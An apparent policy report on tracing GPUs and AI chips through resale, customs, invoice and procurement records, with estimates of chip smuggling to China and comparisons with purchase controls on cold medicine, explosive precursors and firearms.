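A marketplace usually has the best information about both the buyer and the seller. But if the buyer collects the rig in person and pays cash, the marketplace may have only an advert that the miner later deleted.

Liquidators and refurbishers tend to handle larger quantities, which makes their records useful for finding concentrations of cards. But refurbishers often sell to other dealers, so a card can pass through two or three companies before it reaches a user. Similarly, a company running a trade-in scheme knows who gave up the card but may never learn who gets it next.

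Pawnshops keep unusually good records of sellers. Many US states and cities require them to check identity documents and record serial numbers so that the police can look for stolen goods. These records could show that a particular card was in Columbus in March, but they generally don't show who later bought it.

### Laws that identify sellers

Marketplaces in the US and the EU already have to identify some of their sellers. The American INFORM Consumers Act aims to stop people from selling stolen and counterfeit goods online. Tax rules help authorities find undeclared income. In the US, marketplaces and payment companies report sellers on Form 1099-K, and in the EU, marketplaces report them under the DAC7 directive.

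| | INFORM Consumers Act | US Form 1099-K | EU DAC7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | At least 200 sales and $5,000 within 12 months | More than 200 payments and more than $20,000 a year | At least 30 sales, or more than €2,000 a year |
| Do used cards count? | No, only new or unused products | Yes | Yes |
| Main information | Name, contact details, tax number, bank account | Name, address, tax number, total payments | Name, address, tax number, payments by quarter, number of sales |
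| Who receives it? | The marketplace; buyers see some details of larger sellers | Tax authority and seller | Tax authority and seller |

The federal threshold for Form 1099-K was due to fall to $600, but Congress restored the old limits in 2025. Some states set lower limits.

A miner who sells 40 used cards at $560 each takes in $22,400. In the US, the sales don't count under the INFORM Act because the cards are used, and 40 payments are too few to require a federal tax report. In the EU, the marketplace would have to report the seller. Even sales from the six-card rig would probably exceed the EU's €2,000 threshold.

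Neither tax report lists the products, so an official would see 40 sales and a total but couldn't tell whether the items were graphics cards. DAC7 took effect in January 2023 and the INFORM Act in June, too late to cover most of the Ethereum sell-off.

All three rules identify sellers, but someone trying to trace computing power needs to identify buyers. A person who buys 100 used cards from 100 gamers, for €600 each, triggers no DAC7 report, because each gamer has made one small sale. The marketplace has the buyer's name and delivery addresses, but none of the three rules requires it to add up the purchases.

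### How quickly do first-sale records go out of date?

If a share h of cards changes hands each year, a share 1 − h stays with the first buyer after one year. The same share of those cards stays after the next year, and so on. After t years, the share still with the first buyer is:

(1 − h)^t

Nobody has published a reliable value of h for graphics cards, so both values in the table are assumptions.

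| Years after the first sale | If h is 10% | If h is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% |
| 3 | 73% | 42% |
| 5 | 59% | 24% |
| 8 | 43% | 10% |

If owners resell 10% of cards each year, half the first-sale records will list the wrong holder after about six and a half years, or after less than two and a half years if they resell 25%.

Real turnover isn't this steady. If h is normally 10% but reaches 50% in one year because mining collapses, only 41% of cards are still with their first buyer after three years (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5), instead of 73%. Buyers also differ in how often they sell. If half the cards belong to people who sell 5% of their cards a year and half to people who sell 45%, average turnover in the first year is 25%. After five years, 41% of the cards are still with their first buyers, rather than the 24% that steady turnover of 25% would leave, because most of the frequent sellers'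 cards have already gone. An analyst who measured h in the first year and applied it to every later year would therefore treat too many of the old records as out of date.

Resale records can make up some of the loss. Let c be the share of first sales that name the buyer, and r the share of resales that do. If all cards are equally likely to change hands, coverage after t years is:

r + (c − r) × (1 − h)^t

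With c at 60%, r at 30% and h at 25%, coverage after five years is about 37%, compared with 14% without any resale records. As the cards get older, coverage approaches r, however good the original shops' records were. For cards that have already been through a mining boom, an investigator would therefore learn more from marketplaces and refurbishers than from the shops that first sold them.

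## Customs entries, electronic invoices and public tenders

Marketplaces, refurbishers and shops generally keep their sales records private, but governments receive some records too. Importers declare goods to customs, sellers in many countries send their invoices to the tax authority, and public bodies often have to publish what they buy.

### Graphics cards in customs entries

Importers and exporters give each product a Harmonized System code, whose first six digits mean the same thing in almost every country. But countries don't always agree on which code fits a graphics card.

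| Goods | Usual code | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|
| GPU chip on its own | 8542.31 | Processors and controllers of all kinds |
| Graphics card | 8473.30 or 8471.80 | Motherboards and memory modules, or sound cards |
| Workstation or server | 8471.50, sometimes 8471.41 or 8471.49 | Ordinary office PCs, servers without GPUs |

The codes classify a product by its role in a computer, not by its speed, so a $200 gaming card and a $30,000 data-centre card can share a code. Countries can add their own digits. The Southeast Asian countries' common tariff has a code for graphics cards and sound cards, 8471.80.70, but it doesn't separate an RTX 5060 from an RTX 5090. The code for a workstation doesn't show whether the machine contains a graphics card.

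The other fields are more useful. The records offered in Vietnam Export Data's *Vietnam Computers Export to Hongkong* include the date, value, quantity, ports, exporter, importer and a product description. Exporters write the description themselves, and some name the model. *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner, used export data to find six shipments of A100 and H100 GPUs, worth $642,060, bound for two Chinese companies.

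An exporter who wants to hide what is in a shipment can describe it vaguely. According to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*, Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia in May 2025 described as "storage chassis". The company separately disclosed that it had 32 servers with Nvidia H200 GPUs at a Shanghai data centre. Nobody has established that the shipment contained those servers. If it did, they cost about $344,000 each, which is a plausible price for an eight-GPU machine.

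The unit price, value divided by quantity, is often the only clue to the model. Twenty "computer parts" declared at a total of $160,000 work out to $8,000 each. That price would fit a fast workstation card, but it could also fit large server memory modules, especially since memory prices rose.

The US government collects more detail about exports than most data companies can sell. Exporters generally have to file an electronic declaration for goods worth more than $2,500 under one commodity code, or for any goods that need a licence. The declaration names the foreign recipient and classifies it as, for example, a direct user or a reseller. US law keeps these filings confidential. Data companies can obtain the cargo lists of ships arriving in the US, but not those of aircraft, which carry many GPUs.

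### Electronic invoices in Brazil and India

Customs entries usually don't record buyers after the importer, which may be a distributor. Electronic invoices can be used to trace the goods further because each later seller also has to issue one.

When one company in Brazil sells goods to another, a state tax authority normally has to approve the invoice electronically before the goods leave. The invoice lists both companies' tax numbers and each product's description, customs code, quantity, price and, if it has one, barcode number. If a São Paulo engineering firm bought 30 RTX 5090s from three dealers, an official could find all 30 by searching for the model's name and barcodes and grouping the results by the buyer's tax number.

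Brazil's electronic invoice format has fields for firearm serial numbers and vehicle chassis numbers, but none for graphics card serial numbers. A seller can type a card's serial number into a free-text field but doesn't have to, and a system integrator's invoice may list only "workstation".

Brazilian shops send the tax authority a simpler invoice for counter sales, which generally doesn't require the buyer's tax number for purchases below 10,000 reais, or roughly $2,000. An RTX 5090 normally costs more than that, so its invoice should include the buyer's tax number, while someone buying a cheaper card can remain anonymous. Cards that smugglers bring in and sell for cash have no invoice.

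India's system covers fewer sales. Businesses with an annual turnover above 50 million rupees, a little under $600,000, have to register their invoices to other businesses on a government portal, but not those to consumers. Each invoice must include a product code, while the description, barcode and serial number of each item are optional. An Indian invoice could therefore identify 30 individual cards, or show only that a company bought 30 items under code 8473.30.

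Both countries collect this data for tax and restrict who can see it, so another agency would need a legal basis to search it for GPUs.

### What public buyers disclose

A public body that wants to buy computers usually publishes a tender describing them, and later a notice naming the winning supplier and the price. Some Chinese notices list chips that the US bans exporters from sending to China. Buying and selling these chips isn't illegal in mainland China, as South China Morning Post's *Tech war* explains, so the buyers have less reason to hide them.

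C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, from a Washington research nonprofit, covers contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and gives four examples.

| Buyer | Hardware named | Stated purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Four A100 GPUs | Communications management platform | Awarded |
| Shanghai Maritime University | Two A800 GPUs and ten RTX 4090 cards | Remote control of a container terminal | Tender only |
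| Peking University Health Science Centre | Network switch, storage and a Huawei server | Medical AI | Awarded |
| Minzu University of China | Facial recognition server | Smart classrooms | Awarded |

Only two of the four name a GPU model. The Shanghai tender is a rare public record of an institution seeking to buy gaming cards in bulk, but it doesn't show that the university received any.

In all, C4ADS counted at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Many were listed as single lines in large orders for other equipment. Researchers also checked the suppliers against company records and found that the supplier of the four A100s was not an authorised Nvidia distributor in June 2026. This is a reason for suspicion, but the chips could have entered China before the US restricted A100s in October 2022.

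The data company WireScreen carried out a larger search. Costello (2026) describes more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records involving a network of 374 companies. From 2019 to 2025, military buyers made 540 requests for specific models, nearly half of them for A100s or A800s, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. These requests show what the military wanted more reliably than what it received. The total could also include repeat requests from units that failed to find a supplier the first time.

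### Linking tenders to shipments

A customs entry may trace a chip only as far as a trading company, and a tender seldom shows how the chip reached the country. Investigators therefore use company records to find out who owns the trading companies and where customs entries and tenders might be linked.

C4ADS (2026) combined Chinese tenders with Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the shipments included A100s, H100s and AD102 chips.

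The AD102 is the chip in the RTX 4090, so these routes may have carried gaming hardware as well as data-centre GPUs. But Nvidia also uses it in the RTX 6000 Ada workstation card and the slower RTX 4090 D, so a record that lists only "AD102" doesn't show which product it refers to or whether that product was fast enough to need a licence.

The trade data is also uneven. Tom's Hardware reported that one Hong Kong importer, Profit New Limited, traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025. If the $13.4 million includes those chips, one day accounts for about 65% of the total. Some valuable shipments had suspiciously round values and no recorded weight or freight cost. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

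C4ADS followed ownership records to Megaspeed, the large Nvidia customer in Singapore, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. That figure covers imports into Southeast Asia, although Tom's Hardware treated it as hardware that had gone to China. A count quoted by Epoch AI is a better clue to possible diversion. In that count, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, though not necessarily in China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

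The New York Times examined thousands of shipment records from the network of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US blacklisted in 2023. Inspur's American subsidiary, Aivres, exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to the Times article, syndicated in The Indian Express as *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*. More than $3 billion of this was the Blackwell equipment mentioned earlier, and the records don't show it reaching China.

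The reporters found a closer link to China in Maginfra, a company that imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months. The customs entries didn't describe the chips, so ImportGenius, a trade-data firm, looked at unit prices and found over 1,500 servers that cost about as much as advanced AI machines. The reporters connected Maginfra with Inspur through Maginfra's address down the street from Inspur's headquarters, the career of the legal representative of Maginfra's parent company, and patents by former Inspur employees. This evidence of a connection is fairly strong. The evidence about the chips is weaker, because a high price doesn't show whether a GPU is restricted or one that a buyer may import under licence, and US officials did approve a licence for Maginfra to buy H200s in 2026.

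WireScreen's study of the Chinese reseller Foshan Runli Technology started from advertisements. In October 2026, Runli offered Russian customers 80 servers with Nvidia B300 GPUs, which it said were in Malaysia. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* valued the offer at roughly $80 million, based on black-market prices in China. WireScreen matched Runli's name to trade data and found that it had shipped semiconductors and servers to Russia, including to a supplier of the Russian military. The data didn't identify the maker of the processors, and WireScreen couldn't confirm that any shipment contained restricted Nvidia chips. The 80 servers may also never have existed.

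In November 2026, Bloomberg found the serial number of an Nvidia GB300 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell GPUs, in the loan filings of a company at a Shanghai data centre. A public warranty database identified Gigabyte as the manufacturer, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer. Days later, it said it had legally shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer as a sample in late 2025, and that the customer had signed an agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations (The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026)). Neither the loan filings nor Gigabyte's records explained how the rack got from its first buyer to Shanghai.

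### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Cases like these can't give a total because nobody knows how many others remain hidden. Epoch AI therefore built two estimates of the chips smuggled to China through 2025 and combined them. One starts with the diversion of chips from legal supply chains, the other with their resale in China.

The diversion estimate begins with allegations in indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025 about roughly 157,000 chips, which together have the computing power of 282,000 H100s. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of that power. Epoch AI reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling.

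A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the last step matters. If the equivalent of 141,000 H100s, half of the alleged computing power, really went to China, then the total smuggled there is 141,000 divided by the share of smuggling that investigators have detected.

| Share detected | Estimated total, in H100s |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,410,000 |
| 25% | 564,000 |
| 80% | 176,000 |

Epoch AI's own median estimate is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% in its main text, but 10% to 60% in a note. The full diversion model produces a median of about 530,000 H100s, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

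Epoch AI calculates its resale estimate by multiplying the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. Journalists found 70 to 100 apparent sellers in 2024 but spoke to only some of them. Sales ranged from dozens of chips a month to single orders of 2,000. If 75 dealers each sold 1,600 chips in a year, the total would be 120,000. Epoch AI thinks dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips, which would raise the total to around 146,000. After converting different models into H100 equivalents and adding up both years, Epoch AI gets a median of 700,000, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

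Epoch AI runs each model many times with different assumptions and averages the results, giving more weight to the diversion model. This produces the earlier combined estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 466,000 physical chips, because a newer chip such as the B200 counts as more than one H100.

The range is wide mainly because the detection rate and the dealers' sales are both largely guesses. It may still be too narrow. Averaging the two models' estimates lets their errors partly cancel, which is why the combined lower limit is higher than either model's. But the errors may be related, because some cases appear in both sets of evidence. All the chips named in Epoch AI's case lists are data-centre products, so the estimate doesn't establish how many gaming cards smugglers moved.

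### Malaysia's plan for data centres

Malaysia is preparing to collect some of the missing information itself. On 12 November 2026, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said a planned law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*. The government also wants to know who operates each site and where it is. Fifty-five of the 117 approved data-centre projects were already running.

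Johari later limited the duty to GPUs under US export controls. The digital ministry expects to introduce a data-centre bill in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. An analyst quoted in the article warned that companies renting out data-centre space may know little about who ultimately uses the computers, and that confidentiality agreements protect many of their customers.

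The minister didn't say whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers. A count alone would be of limited use. By the TPP figures in the earlier tables, 10,000 B300s have almost seven times the computing power of 10,000 RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards, although both need a licence. Electricity use can't give a reliable count of GPUs, but it could reveal a site that had imported thousands of them and was barely running.

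The number of GPUs imported also doesn't show how many are still in the country. Malaysia has required permits to export advanced US chips since July 2025 (Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*), so officials could subtract recorded exports from imports and compare the result with the number of GPUs in each data centre. They would have to inspect the data centres, since smugglers wouldn't apply for permits and their exports wouldn't be recorded. Johari has asked Nvidia for its records of Malaysian buyers, and said that his government needs to see shipping manifests before it can accuse anyone of re-exporting chips (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*).

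The plan's data-centre count would miss Harbor's 20 workstation cards in Penang, because they are in an engineering office. Malaysian customs might have an entry for them, and the US would have the distributor's monthly export report.

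## Purchase logs for medicines, explosive ingredients and firearms

Customs entries and export reports seldom show where a graphics card goes after its first delivery. For a few ordinary goods that some people misuse, governments make sellers record the buyers. American pharmacies log sales of a cold medicine, European chemical sellers check who buys explosive ingredients, and American gun dealers keep files that police can use to trace a weapon.

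### A cold medicine with a purchase limit

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant, but people who make methamphetamine in small American laboratories also need it. In 2004, Oklahoma became the first state to make customers show photo identification to buy it, and more than 30 other states had passed controls on retail sales by November 2005. A federal law, the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, followed in March 2006.

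In the US, each customer may buy at most 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days (FDA, 2017). Shops keep the product behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. The customer shows photo identification, writes their name, their address and the time of sale in a logbook, and signs it. The seller records the product and quantity and checks the customer's name against the identification.

A pharmacist with a paper logbook can enforce the limit only within one shop, because the logbook doesn't show what the customer bought elsewhere. Many states therefore adopted a shared electronic log, usually the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx). The shop enters the sale, and NPLEx adds up that person's purchases in every participating state. If the new sale would break the limit, the shop receives an alert to refuse it. The shop can override the alert if, for example, a customer threatens the staff.

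In the 11 states that used NPLEx in 2011, shops completed 15.5 million sales and the system blocked 435,000, or about one for every 36 completed, according to *Drug Control* (2013), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Some blocked customers may have lost track of their purchases, so the number of blocked sales isn't a count of attempts to make drugs.

The blocks didn't bring down the number of laboratories. The table shows how many laboratories, dump sites and sets of equipment the police reported finding.

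| | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | Electronic tracking began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Over 24,000 | About 7,000 | Over 15,000 | Varied by state |
| Kentucky | 622 | 310 | 1,359 | 2008 |
| Oklahoma | 914 | 114 | 880 | 2006 |
| Tennessee | 2,369 | 603 | 2,153 | 2006 |

Law enforcement officials gave most of the credit for the fall after 2004 to the new purchase limits and identity checks. They attributed the later rise mainly to users learning a simpler way to make small batches and to producers recruiting other people to buy the legal maximum for them, a practice known as smurfing. Numbers might have risen further without electronic tracking. The Tennessee Comptroller of the Treasury (2013), which reviewed the state's policy, warned that the rules were too new and the crime data too limited for firm conclusions.

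Blocking a sale may achieve little. In Tennessee, a group of at least eight people used more than 70 false identities to buy 664 grams over nine months, and NPLEx stopped only one of their purchases. Eight people buying 9 grams a month in their own names could have bought 648 grams in that time, so the false identities probably did more to hide the buyers than to increase how much they could buy.

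Blocking sales can also deprive the police of evidence. Before NPLEx, systems in Indiana and Tennessee let people exceed the limit and then reported them, which gave officers a reason to seek a search warrant. After the switch, buyers stayed within the limit and officers found suspects harder to identify. NPLEx can still help when the police already have a suspect. A Tennessee task force set an alert for one man, received an e-mail when he bought pseudoephedrine, and found that he had sold it to a methamphetamine producer in Mississippi.

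### Prescriptions, lawful buyers and supply from Mexico

Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further and required a prescription. GAO estimated that this cut Oregon's rate of laboratory incidents by more than 90% after adjusting for other factors. But two academic studies from 2012 found no such effect, and incidents also fell by 76% to 94% in the states around Oregon, none of which required a prescription. Evidence from Missouri is more persuasive. Incidents rose by nearly 7% statewide in 2011 but fell by almost half in the south-east, where most of the towns and counties with a prescription rule are.

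Requiring prescriptions also inconvenienced lawful buyers. Mississippi's recorded sales and prescriptions fell 74%, from about 749,000 packs in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. Some of the lost sales would have supplied laboratories, but many customers presumably switched to another medicine or went without. An industry-backed study had predicted an 83% drop in use if prescriptions became compulsory, according to Pink Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013). Mississippi's experience makes that forecast look more plausible than its industry backing might suggest.

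Some buyers crossed a state border. Customers with Mississippi identity documents made more than 172,000 purchases in neighbouring states after those states joined NPLEx. Arkansas responded by requiring a prescription from anyone without local or military identification.

Supply also came from much further away. The US Drug Enforcement Administration estimated that Mexican trafficking organisations produced about 80% of the methamphetamine that Americans used, and the drug remained widely available in Oregon after its local laboratories had almost disappeared. The controls therefore seem to have reduced local fires, poisonings and clean-up costs much more than they reduced drug use.

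Manufacturers of the medicine pay for NPLEx, so it costs the states nothing, though GAO cautioned that this funding might not last. The log records every buyer to stop a small minority, so it mostly reduces the privacy of people with colds.

### Could shops run a shared log for GPUs?

Customers can get around voluntary shop limits by buying one GPU from each of several chains. A shared log would fix this, and it would be technically easy because shops already send card payments for approval while the customer waits.

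The 30-day limit on medicine wouldn't work for GPUs, because GPUs aren't used up the way medicine is. A GPU log would have to add up each owner's purchases over several years and subtract any cards sold, so it would also need records of second-hand sales.

Smurfing might be harder with GPUs because a large AI system needs so many. Passing the US limit of 12 million TPP for remote access would take 1,790 RTX 5090s, which would require 358 helpers if each could buy only five. But the helpers would be easy to pay. Producers paid smurfs $30 to $100 for a $7 box of pseudoephedrine, while a 10% markup on a $2,000 card would earn a helper $200.

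A log that identified buyers by driving licence would also work poorly for company purchases. If an engineering firm had 30 employees each buy one workstation card, the log would list 30 buyers with no apparent connection unless it also recorded who paid.

### Explosive ingredients in the European Union

Some chemicals with everyday uses can also be used to make home-made explosives. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) restricts private buyers' access to the most dangerous of these chemicals and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions. It replaced 2013 rules that the European Union concluded had reduced the threat but needed strengthening.

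Private buyers generally can't get the restricted chemicals, although a country may license people to buy some of them up to a maximum concentration. The seller must then check the licence and the buyer's identity, and write the amount sold on the licence, so the next seller can see earlier purchases without consulting a central database.

The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists bans in 17 countries, including Norway, which applies the rules although it is not an EU member. Eight countries issue licences, but Portugal licenses only one chemical and Sweden four.

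A business can buy the restricted chemicals for its work. The seller must ask for proof of identity from the person placing the order, the company's name, address, tax number and line of business, and the chemical's intended use. If the company places similar orders within a year, the seller doesn't have to ask again. The seller keeps the answers for 18 months and shows them to the authorities on request.

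The reporting duty covers these sales and a wider list of chemicals that anyone may buy. Sellers and online marketplaces must report a transaction within 24 hours if they have reasonable grounds to find it suspicious. Warning signs include a customer who can't explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity, refuses to show identification or insists on paying a large sum in cash. Sellers must also report large thefts and disappearances.

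Reports go to a national contact point, usually in the police, though Germany has one in each of its 16 states. Contact points receive reports by e-mail or telephone, so someone who placed small orders in several countries could look unremarkable to each seller and police force.

No EU-wide total of these reports appears to be public, so we can't tell how many there are or how often they lead to an arrest. The European Commission began an evaluation and consulted the public between March and June 2025. Its proposed revision is meant to fix shortcomings found by that evaluation, according to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*. The Commission names attacks in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon between 2015 and 2019 in which terrorists used home-made explosives. All happened under the 2013 rules, which already included a reporting duty. The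 attacks show that some attackers got past those rules, but not how many others the rules stopped.

The burden on private buyers varies by country. A hobbyist can apply for a licence in Finland but has to find a substitute in France. Businesses have to answer more questions, although regular customers avoid much of the repetition through the yearly exemption. The intrusion on privacy is also fairly limited, since most records stay with the seller, who has to keep them for only 18 months.

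### What GPU sellers could borrow from chemical sellers

The business questions would suit GPU sales well. A reseller could ask anyone ordering 50 RTX 5090s for a company name, tax number and intended use. Sellers already collect much of this for export screening, but American dealers rarely have to collect it from domestic customers. The answers would fit on one form, which the reseller would keep and hand over only if an authority had a reason to ask for it.

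A duty to report suspicious orders would also be harder to evade than a fixed limit, because a buyer couldn't be sure which orders would be reported. But a computer shop can't judge a GPU order as easily as a chemical supplier can judge a chemical order, because the supplier may know how much of a product a hairdresser or a farm normally needs. A film studio, a university and a reseller could each have a good reason to buy 50 cards, so shop staff might report buyers who merely seemed unfamiliar, or report nobody.

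The ban on private buyers makes sense for chemicals because a single purchase can contribute to a bomb and few private customers need them. Neither reason applies to gaming cards, so a GPU rule would have to leave ordinary purchases alone and concentrate on large ones.

### How police trace a gun

Since 1968, American law has required makers and importers to mark each gun with a serial number, and licensed dealers to record every gun they receive and sell. It doesn't require a national register of ordinary guns. *National Tracing Center* (2023), from the US firearms agency ATF, explains how staff use these separate records to trace a gun that police have found.

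The police send ATF the gun's maker, model, calibre and serial number. ATF staff check the description, because about 30% of guns are misidentified, and search the records they already have. If they find nothing, they ask the manufacturer or importer which wholesaler received the gun. The wholesaler names the dealer, and the dealer finds the form that the buyer filled in. Each company has 24 hours to answer. ATF said in a reply to public comments that a successful trace involves 3.5 companies on average and that the average processing time is 9.3 days.

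Congress has permanently barred ATF from spending money to centralise dealers' records, but the agency offers manufacturers, importers and wholesalers a free service called NTC Connect. A participating company lets ATF search its electronic sales file for one serial number at a time, and the data stays with the company. ATF used the service more than 310,000 times in 2021.

When a gun dealer closes, its records go to ATF. Staff used these files in 46% of traces in 2022 and 2023, so a law that relied only on dealers still in business would leave out records that many traces use. ATF received more than 65 million pages in 2021 and ended the year with a backlog of 47 million. Parsons (2026) explains in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* that staff can search the digitised records by serial number but not by owner's name.

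### Reports of multiple sales

When one person buys two or more handguns from a dealer within five business days, the dealer also has to tell ATF. In 2021, dealers reported 669,111 such sales, involving 1.54 million guns. If police later find one of the guns, ATF can identify the buyer immediately without contacting each company in turn.

ATF deletes the buyer's name after two years unless a trace has linked the sale to a criminal investigation. This protects lawful buyers, but half of the guns traced to a buyer in 2023 had been sold at least 2.9 years earlier, so ATF would often have to ask the dealer for the name.

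Reports of multiple sales are useful for handguns. ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* found that 9.5% of the guns traced to a buyer in 2023 had been part of a multiple sale. A similar reporting rule for certain rifles in four states on the Mexican border has contributed much less. From 2011 to 2021, it helped complete 2,213 traces, or about 0.05% of all requests.

### What share of traces succeed?

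The answer depends on what counts as success.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer or importer confirmed, requests in 2021 | 84% |
| Buyer identified, guns found in 2023 | 80% |
| Buyer was also the person found with the gun, among guns traced to a buyer in 2022 and 2023 | 13% |
| Successful trace despite a damaged or removed serial number, 2021 | 23% |

The 80% is a better measure of whether dealers' files lead to a buyer than the 84% ATF gives for "completed" traces, because a completed trace may identify only the manufacturer. The third row matters most to somebody looking for the current holder. Together, the second and third rows imply that traces led directly to the person who had the gun for only about 10% of the guns. The true share may be somewhat higher, because police had not identified anyone in possession of the gun in almost a third of the cases with a known buyer.

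Guns used in crimes are also more likely than others to have been stolen or resold, so these figures can't predict how often a GPU is still with its first buyer. They do illustrate how a good record of first sales can fail to identify current owners, because private sellers often leave no record and a trace usually ends with the last person who bought from a licensed dealer.

ATF has partly filled this gap by requiring some dealers to report the used guns they take in. The rule applies to dealers who had at least 25 guns traced to them in a year, counting only guns that police recovered within three years of sale. These dealers send ATF the serial numbers every quarter, without buyers' names. A later trace can then go straight to the dealer who resold the gun.

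### Objections to gun records

The main objection is that dealers' files could become a register of gun owners. Knighton (2026) describes privacy concerns about ATF's stored files from a gun-rights perspective in *House Oversight Hearing on ATF Record Retention Unveils Stunning Facts*. Parsons, writing for a site run by the gun-control group Everytown, replies that four separate provisions of federal law prevent a register. The ban on searches by name is a real safeguard, but a future Congress could repeal it, and the scanned forms would still exist.

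ATF has proposed several rule changes, including a limit on how long sellers' records must be kept. Tuccille (2026), in *ATF Rule Changes Could Ease Restrictions for Gun Owners and Dealers*, welcomes the changes as relief from paperwork. Parsons estimates that the limit could hinder about 50,000 traces a year, or nearly 8% of the 654,000 trace requests in 2023. The loss would be substantial even if this estimate, which comes from a campaign group, is too high.

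A trace can also cast suspicion on an innocent buyer whose gun was stolen. The firearms trade association NSSF quotes ATF's warning that a trace alone doesn't mean the dealer or buyer broke the law. The same would apply to someone whose old graphics card turned up in a smuggler's server.

Registration has held up less well in court than dealers' sales records. After a Texas ruling in August 2026, ATF stopped requiring owners to register silencers and several other items. National Law Review's *ATF Stops Requiring Certain NFA Approvals and Registrations* reports that dealers still have to record their sales. The case depended on a tax that Congress had cut to zero, so it doesn't rule out a chip registry, but Congress would need to give it a secure legal basis.

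### What a GPU trace would need

Police or export officials could trace a GPU in much the same way, from the board partner through the distributor to the shop or reseller. A system like NTC Connect would suit large distributors, which already have electronic records and want to protect their customer lists. It would let them answer a query about one serial number without handing over all their records.

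No general law requires GPU sellers to record serial numbers. Suppose a board partner, distributor, system integrator and reseller each record the serial number for 80% of the cards they handle, and their omissions are unrelated. Investigators could follow only 41% of cards through the full chain (0.8⁴). To match the 80% that ATF achieves with guns, each company would have to record about 95%. Cards rebuilt on new boards would be as hard to trace as guns without serial numbers.

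Someone would also have to keep the records of closed businesses, because nobody is required to collect a small workstation builder's files when it shuts down.

### A shared log or tracing on request?

A shared log can stop a purchase before it happens and reveal that one person has bought from many shops. To do this, it has to collect information about every buyer, and every seller has to join. Tracing on request is much less intrusive because an authority looks up one item at a time. But it can't begin until somebody finds the item, so it would not reveal an unknown collection of 2,000 GPUs.

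For GPUs, the gun system's combination of traces and multiple-sale reports looks more promising than a pharmacy-style log. Sellers would keep ordinary sales in their own files and report only unusually large ones, as banks do with large cash transactions. This would keep most gamers out of any government database, but it would miss a buyer who split an order between dealers, because each report covers one dealer's sales. An authority could reduce that gap by asking large sellers to search for all purchases by a named suspect, but that would be more intrusive than ATF's search for a single serial number.

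The number of sellers and buyers makes a complete log of GPU sales especially hard to justify. About 57,000 ordinary gun dealers, not counting pawnbrokers and manufacturers, had a federal licence in 2023, which ATF can threaten to revoke. Computer shops need no such licence, and anyone can sell a used card online. Pseudoephedrine also has many lawful users (18 million American families, according to an industry figure in Drug Store News), but they buy it from pharmacies that already keep careful records.

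| | Pseudoephedrine, US | Explosive ingredients, EU | Firearms, US | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Pharmacies and other shops | Chemical suppliers, shops, online sellers | Licensed dealers, pawnbrokers, makers; also private owners | Shops, resellers, builders, private owners; no licence |
| Lawful buyers | Millions of families | Many businesses, few private buyers of restricted chemicals | Tens of millions of owners | Tens of millions of gamers, and businesses |
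| After the sale | Buyer consumes it | Buyer usually consumes it | Lasts for decades; owners often resell | Lasts for years; owners often resell |
| Do small quantities matter? | Yes, a few boxes | Yes | Yes, one gun | Rarely, unless a buyer combines many |
| Main record | Shared log of every sale | Seller's file; reports of suspicious sales | Dealer's file; reports of multiple sales | Separate commercial files |
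| Evidence of effect | Blocked many sales, but laboratories increased | No public EU-wide count of reports | About 80% of traced guns lead to a buyer | No comparable system |
| Main way round it | Recruited buyers, false identities, other states | Small orders from several sellers | Private resale, removed serial numbers | All of these, and purchases abroad |
| Main cost to lawful buyers | A log of medicine purchases | Bans, licences and questions | Fear of a register | Would depend on the reporting threshold |

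## Cash reporting by banks as a model for bulk GPU orders

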